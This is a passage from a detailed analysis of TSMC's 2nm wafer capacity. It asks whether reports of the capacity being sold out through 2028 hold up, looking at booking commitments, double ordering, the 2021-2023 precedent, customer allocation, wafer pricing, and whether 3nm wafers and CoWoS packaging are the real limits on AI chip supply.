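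The company has since become bolder. Wei said on the October call that TSMC did not want to leave business to others. Huang expected total spending from 2026 to 2028 to be significantly higher than the $101 billion spent in the previous three years. He gave no figure for 2027, but 张 relayed an average analyst forecast of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. If the average is right, TSMC's spending since the start of 2026 will pass $101 billion well before the end of 2027. Most of the capacity built with the 2027 spending will come too late to change supply in 2028.

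### Quicker ways to get more wafers

TSMC can add some capacity without a new building. It can get more wafers from each machine by shortening processing times and reducing idle time. It can convert tools from an older process to a newer one, as it is doing in Taiwan by converting 5nm equipment to 3nm. It can also use a line with spare capacity to do some of the steps for a process that is short of it.

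Higher productivity is the only one of the three that TSMC has specifically linked to N2. On the results calls in 2026, Wei described tool conversion and flexible use for the 7nm, 5nm and 3nm generations. The reason is probably that N3 would be the natural source of equipment for N2, since the two processes use many similar machines, but N3 is itself so short of capacity that TSMC is building new fabs for it. Taking tools from N3 would shift the shortage to N3 customers.

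Productivity improvements add a small amount of capacity. In January, Wei mentioned gains of 1% or 2% from using AI in TSMC's own fabs, and described them as free to the company. A 2% gain on 100,000 wafers a month is 2,000 more wafers, enough for about 130,000 large AI chips before losses. In the illustrative table, by comparison, new capacity raises the monthly total by an average of almost 6,000 wafers every month in 2027.

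Better yields could help more, particularly early in a ramp and for large chips, because they produce more good chips from the same number of wafers. How much they could help with N2 is uncertain, since a process that already has high yields has less room to improve. A customer that buys whole wafers would benefit directly, because it would get more working chips from its allocation.

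## What it means for capacity to be booked

A customer that has "booked" 2nm wafers for 2028 may have signed a contract and paid a deposit, or it may only have told TSMC how many wafers it expects to need. The press uses the same word for both. Whether the capacity reported as sold out in March is firmly committed depends on the kind of booking, because customers can cancel some for free and others only at great expense.

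### Degrees of commitment

The table lists the main kinds of commitment from loosest to firmest. Terms vary between contracts, and many customers skip some stages.

| Commitment | What the customer has done | Cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Told the foundry how many wafers it expects to need | None, apart from some lost trust |
| Reservation | Agreed with the foundry on a number of wafers for a stated period | Small, unless a contract backs it |
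| Deposit or prepayment | Paid to hold the capacity, usually as credit towards later wafers | Some or all of the money |
| Long-term agreement | Promised to buy a minimum number of wafers or pay for the shortfall | The agreed penalty |
| Purchase order | Ordered a set number of wafers at a set price | Often a fee, which rises as production approaches |
| Wafer started | Let the foundry begin processing | Most or all of the price |

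Foundry customers usually place purchase orders months rather than years ahead. Orders placed by March 2026 could therefore have covered little of 2027 and hardly any of 2028, and TSMC had certainly not started any wafers for 2028. Any bookings for that year must have been forecasts, reservations, deposits or long-term agreements.

Forecasts reaching to 2028 would have been routine for TSMC. Wei said on the January results call that the company now starts working with customers at least two to three years in advance, according to TSMC's transcript. In July he said it had a very good idea of its customers' product roadmaps and production plans for several years ahead. Someone in the supply chain who heard that TSMC had matched all its planned 2028 wafers to particular customers might have been hearing about normal planning.

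Some customers pay to reserve capacity. TSMC's accounts have recorded these payments under headings such as "guarantee deposits" and "temporary receipts from customers". The totals cover every process, and TSMC does not publish the customers' names, the years covered or the terms. The totals therefore don't show whether anyone has booked 2nm capacity.

TSMC's earnings calls add little information. Its "accrued liabilities and others", which can include short-term prepayments, grew by NT$272 billion (about $8.6 billion) in the three quarters to June 2026. But this category also includes many ordinary bills, and TSMC did not break down the increase.

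The English-language outlets that relayed the March claim mentioned no deposit, minimum purchase or penalty. At most, the claim shows that customers had made reservations, and for 2028 it could be describing forecasts rather than reservations.

### What "sold out through 2028" assumes

"Sold out" is a stronger claim than "reserved", and it depends on three premises:

1. Customers have asked for more 2nm wafers than TSMC plans to make in every year through 2028.
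2. They will take the wafers they have asked for.
3. TSMC will not raise its plan.

TSMC would still have wafers to sell if customers had asked for less than its planned output. More wafers will become available if customers later withdraw or TSMC raises its plan.

### What TSMC has said about the shortage

TSMC's executives have spoken all year about the gap between demand and supply without giving figures. In January, ten weeks before the Korea Herald's story, TSMC's chief executive, Wei, called capacity "very tight" and said the company would have to work extremely hard to narrow the gap in 2026 and probably 2027. When an analyst asked whether the year's record budget might bring supply and demand into balance in 2027, Wei pointed instead to 2028 and 2029, when he hoped the gap would narrow.

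TSMC's next earnings call, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), was on 16 April, 17 days after the story. Eight analysts questioned Wei and Huang. None of them asked whether 2nm was sold out through 2028, and neither executive brought it up, so TSMC neither confirmed nor denied the report there. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan came closest when he asked whether supply would still fall short in 2027. Wei said he expected it "to continue to be very tight". Much of the call's discussion of shortages was about 3nm.

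The analysts' silence is weak evidence either way. Each could ask only a couple of questions, and TSMC does not comment on individual customers or market rumours. The analysts may also have felt the report told them nothing new.

In June, Wei told reporters after TSMC's annual shareholders' meeting that demand "has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). On the July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts were assuming that demand for 3nm and more advanced chips exceeded supply by 30% to 50%, and asked whether the true figure was much higher. Wei would not give a number, but called it "a very big gap" (LSEG). When Hariharan asked whether TSMC would still be short of supply at the end of 2027, Wei talked about demand instead. He expected it to be very strong until 2029 or 2030, but was not sure whether it would dip along the way.

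The gap had not closed by October. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, Wei said that TSMC was expanding but customers kept raising their requests, so he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported that the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

Named people who have seen the requests made these statements, which leave little doubt about a shortage through 2027. The statements do not show that it will last into 2028. They also cover TSMC's advanced processes as a group, so they do not show how much of the shortage is in 2nm.

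TSMC also has an interest in sounding confident. Its October call came on a day when Asian chip shares fell sharply, partly over doubts about whether AI companies could keep up their spending. On 23 November, TSMC's Cliff Hou, who also chairs Taiwan's semiconductor industry association, said short-term swings had not changed the industry's growth. He spoke at a meeting Taiwan's premier had called to steady confidence in the economy, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026). Still, TSMC has spent money in line with its public statements.

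### Why customers' requests cannot simply be added up

On the July call, Wei explained why TSMC does not take its customers' figures at face value. He believed every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He said chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC has to make its own judgement.

Honest forecasts can add up to more than real demand when TSMC's customers compete for the same sale. Suppose a cloud company intends to buy a million AI processors. Nvidia expects to supply 700,000, AMD expects to supply 200,000, and the cloud company's own chip designers plan on 300,000. Each forecast is reasonable, but TSMC receives requests for 1.2 million chips. This overlap may have grown recently. Wei said in January that cloud companies, which are often the customers of TSMC's customers, were now asking TSMC for capacity directly. TSMC could therefore hear about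 the same data centre from both the chip designer and the buyer, although talking to both also helps it notice the duplication.

Customers can also ask for more than they need. The industry calls this double ordering, because some buyers place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one when the other delivers. That is hard to do at 2nm, since a design made for TSMC can't be manufactured on Samsung's lines, but a customer can still ask a single foundry for more than it needs.

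Ten customers might each need 100 wafers from a foundry that can make 800. If they all ask for what they need, the foundry can fill 80% of each request, so each customer gets 80 wafers. A customer who foresees this will ask for 125, hoping to receive 100. If all ten do the same, requests rise to 1,250 and each customer still gets 80. The apparent shortage is now 450 wafers, while the real one is 200. If the foundry then expands to 1,000 wafers, it can meet every real need, but its order book still shows a shortage of 250. If it relies on the order book and expands to 1,250, a fifth of its capacity will stand idle when the customers cancel their excess orders.

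Customers are most tempted to pad their orders when they believe capacity is scarce, so a widely repeated story that TSMC is sold out could itself lead them to ask for more.

The analysts' assumption in July can be used to estimate how much padding would explain the whole shortage. If requests exceeded supply by 30%, about 23% of them would have to be unreal, and if they exceeded it by 50%, a third would. Those would be large shares, but similar swings have happened before, including in the slump of 2023.

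### How TSMC checks the demand

TSMC tries to find out what will happen to its chips after delivery. Before setting its 2026 budget, Wei asked the big cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses and looked at their finances. The company also looked into the supply of electricity, turbines, server racks and cooling systems. In July, Wei told analysts that TSMC was checking the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings and locations, to make sure its chips would not end up in storage.

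By October, TSMC had sent teams to the United States to inspect data-centre construction and power supplies. According to 박, TSMC said its own estimate of demand still exceeded supply after allowing for electricity, construction and the cloud companies' spending and finances. This is the best evidence that double ordering does not fully explain the shortage, because the estimate does not rely only on chip designers' requests.

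The checks work better for the near future. An inspector can see whether a building is ready for chips due in six months. Many of the data centres that would use wafers made in late 2028 do not exist yet, so TSMC has to rely on plans, permits and cloud companies' ability to pay, which don't guarantee that those companies will still want the chips.

Customers' requests are probably fairly firm for 2026 and much of 2027, when TSMC itself estimates it will have too few wafers. No public evidence shows that customers must take the wafers they have reserved for 2028.

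### How customers could add to a full order book

Customers reportedly reserved more 2nm capacity after the March report, which should have been hard if TSMC had already sold all its 2nm wafers. In September the Economic Daily News, the newspaper behind the March claim, reported that Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek had recently increased their reservations for the 2nm family by 10% to 20%, according to 董, in *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. TSMC had responded by raising its target for the end of 2026 to 120,000 wafers a month, above the 90,000 to 100,000 the market had expected.

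The two reports can both be true if TSMC's plan was never fixed. The new target is 20% to 33% above the old estimates, so TSMC could have accepted all the extra reservations and been no fuller than before. Alternatively, the customers may have only asked for more and TSMC had not yet agreed, or the 2nm lines may not have been full in March. In each case, a customer who wanted more wafers still had some chance of getting them when capacity was reported "sold out" in March.

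Like the March report, the September report relies on unnamed industry sources and does not give the years to which the extra reservations apply. 董 also describes the new target as reaching the 2027 goal two years early, which cannot be right for a target set for the end of 2026. The rise in reservations came six months after headlines about a shortage, as it would if customers were padding their orders. The report shows that the order book was still changing, but the increase may overstate how much more customers need.

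In April, Wei said that TSMC had not historically added capacity to a process once it had reached its target. The company was now breaking with that practice by building three more 3nm fabs. Analysts can therefore no longer safely treat the planned capacity of an established process as a ceiling, as they reasonably could before that decision.

TSMC raised even its forecast for the current year. In January, it expected 2026 sales to grow by close to 30%. By October, it was forecasting 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). On 2025 sales of $122 billion, the difference is about $17 billion. New buildings can have added almost none of that, so most of it must have come from higher productivity, fuller use of production lines, higher prices and a shift toward more expensive products.

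When the Korea Herald published its story, TSMC still had time to approve new fabs for 2028, but almost no time to do so for 2027. The assumption that TSMC's plan was fixed is therefore weakest for 2028, the year that made the headline striking.

### What happened after the last shortage

TSMC went through a similar period in 2021, when people working and studying at home were buying more computers and carmakers had to stop production lines for lack of chips. Customers who had rarely worried about supply began to sign long-term agreements and pay in advance. Nvidia, for example, disclosed paying about $1.6 billion towards long-term supply in one quarter of 2021, without naming the suppliers. TSMC announced that it would invest $100 billion over three years. In April 2022, it still expected its capacity to be tight for the whole year.

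Demand for phones and computers fell in mid-2022. Companies had more chips in stock than they needed, so they ordered fewer. In October, TSMC warned that its 7nm lines would be less busy than in the previous three years, and it cut its 2022 investment budget from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $56.8 billion | $75.9 billion | $69.3 billion |
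| Wafers shipped (300 mm equivalent) | 14.2 million | 15.3 million | 12.0 million |
| Gross margin | 51.6% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Capital spending | $30.0 billion | $36.3 billion | $30.5 billion |

TSMC's wafer shipments fell by 21% in 2023. It had capacity for about 16 million wafers that year and shipped roughly three-quarters of that. Revenue fell by only 9%, partly because TSMC had raised its prices and was selling more of its expensive advanced wafers.

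The slump hit 7nm hardest. Between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023, its share of TSMC's wafer revenue fell from 26% to 16%, and its sales fell by almost half. A leading process can lose orders too. Sales of 5nm, then the most advanced process in large-scale production, dropped in the first half of 2023 but had recovered by the third quarter.

TSMC did not publish the number of cancelled orders, and some of the decline came from customers who had never made a firm commitment. But long-term agreements did not prevent the slump. In the quarter to July 2022, Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory it no longer expected to sell, and blamed purchase commitments it had made during the shortage. Such agreements move part of the loss from the foundry to the customer. They don't create demand for the chips, and a foundry that enforces them strictly risks losing a customer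 it will need later.

TSMC also redirected some of its planned investment. It spent about $97 billion in the three years, close to what it had announced, but postponed a planned 7nm fab in Kaohsiung when demand for the process weakened. Kaohsiung instead became one of its two 2nm sites.

### How the present shortage compares

Most of the extra demand now comes from a few very rich cloud companies, which TSMC can question directly. In 2021 much of the demand came from consumers, through long chains of device makers and distributors, and TSMC could not easily see where the chips went. Hoarding is also less attractive now, because an AI processor costs far more than most of the chips that companies stockpiled in 2021, and a better one usually replaces it within a year or two.

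In 2021, TSMC also tried to work out which customers' needs were real, when its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said publicly that some companies were accumulating chips. It still had idle lines two years later. Its current checks seem more thorough, and data centres are easier to inspect than warehouses full of small components, but nobody will know how well the checks work until demand weakens.

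TSMC is more exposed to a fall in AI spending than it was in 2022. That year, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 41% of its revenue, and smartphones brought in 39%. By the third quarter of 2026, the shares were 68% and 21%, according to 郑. If AI spending fell, several of the largest customers would probably cut their requests at the same time, and phone makers could not use all the wafers they gave up.

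Customers also still order capacity long before they use it. In 2022, TSMC forecast a tight year and then, only six months later, issued its warning about 7nm. The Korea Herald's claim extended 33 months ahead. A shortage can last that long, and this one has already lasted longer than many predicted, but a reservation made in March 2026 is poor evidence of what a customer will want in December 2028.

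## Which companies get the 2nm wafers, and for which chips

The Korea Herald named Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Apple as the main holders of TSMC's 2nm capacity. All four are probably customers, but they need the wafers in different years, and at least four other companies want them too. TSMC does not publish each customer's share of the capacity, so the evidence is a few product announcements and many press reports.

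The table lists the main chips. "2nm" means that the source did not say which version of the process the chip would use.

| Company | Chip | Process | Expected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone processor | 2nm | 2026 | Press reports relayed by TrendForce |
| Qualcomm | Top phone processor | 2nm | 2026 | Press reports relayed by TrendForce |
| MediaTek | Top phone processor | N2P | Late 2026 | MediaTek's announcement |
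| AMD | Venice server processor | N2 | 2026 | AMD's announcement |
| AMD | MI455X AI processor | 2nm and 3nm | Second half of 2026 | AMD's announcement |
| Google | Eighth-generation TPU | 2nm | Third quarter of 2027 | Press reports relayed by TrendForce |
| Amazon | Trainium 4 | 2nm | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Press reports relayed by TrendForce |
| Nvidia | Feynman AI processor | A16 | 2028 | Nvidia's roadmap for the year, press reports for the process |
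| Meta | Not named | 2nm family | Not given | Press reports relayed by GMT8 Press |

### Apple and the other phone companies

Most of the early wafers seem to be for phones. Apple is reportedly the largest buyer, but reports differ on which capacity its share refers to. TrendForce's *Samsung Set to Benefit from TSMC’s ‘N-2’ Rule* (2025) relayed a Korean report that Apple had secured nearly half of TSMC's 2nm capacity. Around the start of February 2026, TrendForce cited a claim that Apple had more than half of the "initial" capacity. By the end of March, Çıtak put Apple's share at "over 50%" of the early allocation for both 2026 and 2027.

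Rough arithmetic makes the claim plausible for 2026. At $30,000 a wafer, TSMC's third-quarter N2 sales equal about 125,000 wafers. Half of those would make 40 million chips of 100 mm², or 32 million if 80% worked. That would be a reasonable stock for launching a new range of expensive iPhones.

The claim is much less plausible for 2027. Apple sells roughly 240 million iPhones a year, including older models. Even if all of them had a 2nm chip of that size, Apple would need about 470,000 wafers, or 29% of the 1.62 million wafers in the illustrative capacity table for 2027. iPads and Macs would add to this, but probably not enough to reach half. Either Apple's share will fall in 2027 or TSMC's capacity will be far smaller than the press estimates.

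The press also disagrees about which phone company comes next. The Commercial Times named Qualcomm alongside Apple as a main 2nm customer for 2026, while TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored to be the first customer for TSMC's most advanced A16* expected most of the early chips to go to Apple and MediaTek, a Taiwanese competitor of Qualcomm. The Korea Herald's list leaves out MediaTek, which announced in September 2025 that it had taped out a 2nm phone processor at TSMC. The gains MediaTek quoted, 18% in speed or 36% in power, are those of N2P. A year later, the Economic Daily News included MediaTek among the companies that had raised their 2nm reservations.

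*Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) reports that phone companies moved to 2nm mainly to secure more supply, because 3nm was even more heavily booked. This was in July, more than three months after 2nm had supposedly sold out. Çıtak reported in March that customers had reserved every 2nm slot, but also that TSMC had stopped accepting new 3nm projects and was steering customers to 2nm. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a chip project that starts in 2026 will typically need its wafers in about 2028, and TSMC would have had little reason to steer customers to 2nm if it had no 2nm wafers left for that year.

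Supply of 2nm wafers was still limited. By September, phone companies had moved only selected top models to 2nm and might have to keep splitting their ranges between 2nm and other processes through 2027, according to Liu (2026) in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy*.

### AMD

AMD's use of N2 is the best documented of the four. In April 2025, the company announced that Venice, its next server processor, was the first high-performance computing chip taped out on N2 and would launch in 2026. In January 2026, it described the MI455X, an AI processor that combines 2nm and 3nm parts. The Commercial Times expected AMD's AI processors to reach larger volumes from 2027, which fits a launch late in 2026.

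AMD assembles these products from several smaller chips, called chiplets, and uses 2nm for only some of them. Each processor therefore contains less 2nm silicon than its total size suggests, so AMD could be an important 2nm customer with a fairly small share of the wafers.

### Is Nvidia a 2nm customer?

Whether Nvidia counts as a 2nm customer depends on whether "2nm" includes A16. Its Blackwell processors use a 4nm process and its Rubin processors a 3nm one. According to Overclock3D's *Nvidia to power its next-gen “Feynman”, GPUs with TSMC A16*, the company plans to skip N2 and use A16 for Feynman. heise online's *Nvidia to become TSMC's first customer for A16 technology* relayed the same claim from Taiwan's Commercial Times, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Reportedly The First & Only Customer For TSMC’s Bleeding-Edge A16 Process* relayed a report from DigiTimes, also Taiwanese, that Nvidia was the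 only A16 customer so far.

Nvidia's roadmap lists Feynman for 2028, and heise online thought samples could ship in 2027. That would explain the Korean report from December 2025 that Nvidia's 2nm production would begin in 2027. None of these reports names an Nvidia chip that uses N2 itself.

On this evidence, Nvidia is a customer for TSMC's 2nm family but not for N2 itself. Some press reports place it outside the family too. TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Offer First Look at Feynman at GTC 2026* relayed a description of Feynman as Nvidia's first chip on a "1nm-class process". The Korea Herald's list, which Nvidia heads, makes sense only if it counts A16 and covers wafers made in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia probably receives very few of the 2nm wafers TSMC is making in 2026.

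Stocktwits' *Nvidia Hits A Snag?* cites a report by the Taiwanese site cnYES that, under the reported redesign of Feynman, Nvidia would make only the most critical parts on A16 and move the rest to N3P, a version of 3nm. Stocktwits dated the cnYES report to a Sunday. Given the time difference, it was probably part of the same round of coverage as the Economic Daily News story of Monday 23 March, so it may not be independent confirmation.

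Nvidia is the only customer for A16 but could not get enough of it, probably because A16 and N2 share most of their manufacturing steps and Nvidia has to compete with N2 customers for the same TSMC production lines. A16 also needs extra equipment to build the power wiring on the back of the wafer, which could separately limit its output.

Nvidia could save a lot of A16 capacity by moving part of each chip to N3P. Suppose each processor needs two 800 mm² chips. One A16 wafer holds about 65 of these chips, enough for 32 processors before losses. If Nvidia moved half of each chip's area to N3P, a wafer would hold about 143 of the remaining 400 mm² chips, enough for 71 processors. But Nvidia would then need more 3nm wafers, which are also scarce.

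### Google, Amazon and Meta

The big cloud companies design some of their own AI processors, often called XPUs. The Commercial Times expected Google to adopt 2nm in the third quarter of 2027 for its eighth-generation TPU, and Amazon to follow a quarter later with Trainium 4. Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna, has recently obtained more capacity on the older 3nm process, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

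The evidence is weakest for Meta. The March reports described it as competing with Nvidia for 2nm wafers but didn't specify a chip, date or quantity.

These companies may be missing from lists of TSMC's customers partly because they often work through a partner, which may place the wafer order. Broadcom and MediaTek, for example, both help Google develop its TPUs.

More companies are likely to compete for 2nm wafers. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*, reported in July that customers had taped out four times as many designs on N2 as on N3 at the same stage. Some of these designs will sell in small numbers, so wafer demand won't necessarily be four times as high. The figure still suggests that companies other than the four in the March story are also seeking N2 capacity.

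### Why the mix of chips matters

N3 went through a similar change. Most of its early demand came from phones and PCs, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, but N3 capacity has since become one of the main limits on the supply of AI chips. Large AI chips become more practical to make as yields improve.

The number of AI chips that 2nm can supply depends heavily on how TSMC divides the wafers. If a wafer holds 640 phone chips or 65 large AI chips, moving 10% of the 2027 wafers in the illustrative table from phones to AI would mean about 104 million fewer phone chips and 10.5 million more AI chips, before losses. A report that capacity was "sold out" would be true in both cases.

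### How TSMC shares out scarce wafers

TSMC has not published rules for allocation. Its executives' remarks and press reports suggest that it considers how early a customer commits, how closely the customer has worked with TSMC, how much the customer buys, and whether the different types of chip are in balance.

Customers that commit early usually also work with TSMC on development. Wei told analysts in July that a customer has to understand the technology and try it on test chips before TSMC prepares the capacity (LSEG). TSMC can then plan a new fab around that customer's products, whereas a latecomer has to ask for wafers already planned for someone else. An early partner with a large, predictable order, like Apple, is especially useful because TSMC can fill new lines with a single design and use it to find faults in the manufacturing process.

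A customer's size affects its share of capacity throughout a process's life. DigiTimes's supply-chain sources said in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, including packaging, but Chen reported that TSMC was adjusting the allocation as large customers' orders changed.

Wei confirmed in July that TSMC was also working with customers to allocate wafers "to balance the CPU, GPU, XPU's ratio". An AI data centre needs both CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, and GPUs, the type of AI processor that Nvidia and AMD sell. If a system uses one CPU for every two GPUs, a cloud company with 100 GPUs and only 40 CPUs can use just 80 of the GPUs. Giving the next wafers to the CPU maker would then add more AI capacity than giving them to the GPU maker. Wei said AI agents were increasing the need for CPUs, which helps AMD's case for Venice wafers.

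TSMC may also have begun to consider whether its customers can pay. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* relayed a Chinese report, based on unnamed industry sources, that TSMC was considering customers' finances and the progress of their data centres. TSMC reportedly sets a credit limit for each customer and asks for cash for orders above it. The report fits what TSMC has said about inspecting data centres. If it is accurate, the policy favours rich companies such as Apple and Nvidia over AI start-ups that depend on borrowed money.

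These practices tend to keep wafers with a few large customers. On the July call, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research said TSMC's five largest customers seemed to be taking a bigger share of its business than ever before, and asked about the risk. Wei replied that this was "not our concern" and that many new companies were entering the AI industry. But many of those companies depend on the same AI spending as TSMC's existing customers.

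### Why TSMC does not simply raise the price

TSMC is raising its prices, but it has chosen to ration its scarce wafers rather than charge so much that some customers give up. Wei said in July that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it and he did not want to "squeeze them out from the market". He joked that he was jealous of memory makers' 86% gross margins, though TSMC's own margin was still high at 68%.

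Higher wafer prices would probably move wafers from phone chips to AI chips. Suppose a phone-chip company sells its processors for $200 and 80% of the chips on each wafer work. Each wafer then produces about $102,000 of sales. Suppose an AI company sells a processor containing two large chips for $30,000, and 60% of those chips work. Each wafer then produces 19 processors, worth $570,000. If the price of a wafer doubled from $30,000 to $60,000, the added cost would equal 29% of the phone-chip company's sales per wafer and about 5% of the AI company's. These selling prices are assumptions, but there would still be a gap if they were considerably wrong.

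TSMC has good reasons not to let that happen. Phone companies buy new chips every year and were its main early customers for several process generations, and TSMC would need their orders again if AI spending fell. Customers also choose a process years before they use it, and they would be less willing to depend on TSMC if they expected sharp price increases whenever wafers were scarce. Very high prices would also give them a stronger reason to help a competitor improve.

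Still, TSMC may be becoming less restrained. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources heard the company assert its bargaining power more explicitly on the October results call.

### What the wafers cost

Press estimates of wafer prices vary, and large customers probably pay less than small ones. In September 2025, TweakTown cited analysts who put Apple's 2nm wafers at close to $27,000 and A16 wafers at over $30,000. In March 2026, Çıtak put 2nm wafers at more than $30,000 and 3nm wafers at about $20,000.

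If those last two figures are right, a 2nm wafer costs 50% more but holds only about 15% more chips of the same design, so each chip would cost about 30% more at equal yields. Customers who move to 2nm are therefore paying for lower power use, higher speed or access to supply.

Çıtak reported that TSMC planned to raise prices for processes below 5nm by 3% to 5% a year from 2026 until at least 2029. Prices across the foundry industry rose by an average of 5% to 15% in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce figures relayed by 赵 in *台积电已通知客户，成熟制程2027年1月起涨价、预计涨幅为个位数百分比*. That range includes older processes and other foundries, so it is not a guide to the price of 2nm wafers.

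In July the bank Nomura expected TSMC's prices for 2nm, 3nm and 5nm to rise by 5% to 10% in 2027, as 赵 reported. Later that month Nikkei Asia reported the same range for TSMC's advanced and older processes. Sohail's *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (2026) noted that the Nikkei report did not say whether 2nm was included. It quoted a TSMC spokesperson, who did not deny the increase and called the company's pricing "strategic, not opportunistic". According to TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026), TSMC had already finished negotiating with its customers.

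In September, however, DigiTimes reported smaller price increases of 3% to 6% from January 2027, with those for 2nm and 3nm among the largest (杨, in *台积电明年1月起上调晶圆代工价格3%至6%，订单能见度延伸至2030年*). This report is more recent and specifically includes 2nm, so an increase of about 5% or 6% seems most likely, though 10% is possible. In November, TechSpot reported that chip designers in Taiwan had been told to expect increases of 10% to more than 20%, but that range covered several foundries.

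Even a 10% price increase would add $3,000 to a $30,000 wafer, or about $6 for each working phone chip and $158 for each $30,000 AI processor in the example above. If demand exceeds supply by 30% to 50%, as analysts assumed in July, price increases of this size will not close the gap, and TSMC will still have to decide who gets the wafers.

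## Whether 2nm wafers are what limits AI chips

Even if customers had reserved every 2nm wafer through 2028, that would leave AI companies with fewer chips only if 2nm wafers were their scarcest input. In 2026 other inputs were scarcer. Most of that year's AI processors used TSMC's 3nm and 4nm processes, and by July TSMC was also short of the capacity to package them.

### What makes a constraint binding

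An input is a binding constraint if more of it would raise output while every other input stayed the same. An AI accelerator, meaning an AI processor packaged with its memory, needs at least four inputs: logic wafers, packaging, memory and a data centre with enough power to run it. If each letter below stands for the number of accelerators that one input could support in a year, the number that go to work is

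A = min(L, P, M, D)

Suppose there are logic wafers for 10 million accelerators, packaging for 8 million, memory for 9 million and data-centre power for 12 million. Only 8 million accelerators can be put into use. Packaging for another million would raise that to 9 million, but more wafers would not raise it at all. Any packaging beyond that would go unused because there is only enough memory for 9 million.

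The scarcest input can differ between companies and change over time. One company may lack packaging while another lacks power, and designers can sometimes use less of a scarce input. TSMC also shifts spending towards whatever is limiting its output. Wei told analysts in July that the bottleneck was sometimes in wafer production and sometimes in packaging and testing, according to LSEG's transcript. Two inputs can therefore be almost equally scarce, in which case adding only one of them increases output very little.

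### Which processes AI accelerators use

The table lists some of the main accelerators on sale or due in 2026.

| Accelerator | Process for the main chips | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 4nm | Late 2024 |
| AMD MI350 series | 3nm | 2025 |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 3nm | December 2025 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 3nm | January 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3nm | Second half of 2026 |
| AMD MI455X | 2nm and 3nm | Second half of 2026 |

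AMD's MI455X is the exception. The 2nm chips that the press expects from Google and Amazon are not due until late 2027, and Nvidia's Feynman is planned for 2028.

TSMC's sales show the same pattern, with most of the growth in high-performance computing revenue coming from processes other than N2. That revenue rose by about $13 billion, from $18.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $31.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. N2 brought in at most $3.7 billion in that third quarter, and phone chips probably accounted for much of it. Even if all N2 sales had been for data-centre chips, they would explain at most 28% of the increase. Sales of N3 rose by about $6 billion over the same period.

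A full 2nm line therefore affects phones and server processors first. It could still slow AI data centres, since AMD's Venice CPU uses N2 and a shortage of CPUs can leave accelerators idle. But cloud companies can buy CPUs made on older processes, which are somewhat less efficient.

### The 3nm shortage

TSMC has kept expanding N3 capacity, although the process has been in volume production since late 2022. Foundries usually stop expanding a process of that age because the customers who pay most for new technology are about to move on, and a fab built late has fewer years to earn back its cost. In April, Wei said AI and high-performance computing were driving demand for N3.

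TSMC made an exception for N3 because of that demand. In April it announced three N3 fabs, and by October it had added a fourth.

| N3 fab | Start of volume production | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | On schedule in October 2026 |
| Phoenix, Arizona (second fab) | Third quarter of 2027 | Building complete, tools going in |
| Tainan, Taiwan (a further fab) | First half of 2028 | Announced in October 2026 |
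| Kumamoto, Japan (second fab) | 2028 | TSMC had not announced its process in January 2026 |

These dates mark the start of production. Wei said in April that a new fab then takes one to two years to ramp up, according to TSMC's transcript, so even the first of the four may not reach full output until 2028 or 2029. Until then, most of the extra N3 wafers have to come from higher productivity and converting 5nm tools. Conversion leaves fewer tools for making Blackwell chips, whose 4nm process belongs to the 5nm generation, but it becomes easier as Nvidia's customers move to Rubin.

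At its 2026 symposium, TSMC showed the combined capacity of N3 and the 5nm generation growing by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, though Wei hinted in July at bigger plans, which may include these nodes. In January, TSMC had forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by more than 50% a year from 2024 to 2029. Higher prices and more packaging can explain part of the gap between these growth rates. For the rest, accelerators need a larger share of the wafers, mostly from those that would otherwise be used for phone chips.

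A shortage of 2nm wafers can reduce the supply of AI chips even in a year when hardly any AI chips use 2nm, because phone companies free N3 wafers for AI when they move their chips to N2. If the shortage kept 50 million phone chips of 100 mm² on N3, they would use about 98,000 N3 wafers at an 80% yield. Those wafers could have supplied the main chips for 1.9 million accelerators, assuming two 800 mm² chips in each and a 60% yield.

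### The packaging shortage

An accelerator contains several pieces of silicon that must exchange data quickly. In CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) packaging, TSMC places the logic chips and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. It then mounts the assembly on a substrate, which connects it to the rest of the server. Phone processors use other packaging, so a CoWoS shortage mainly affects AI.

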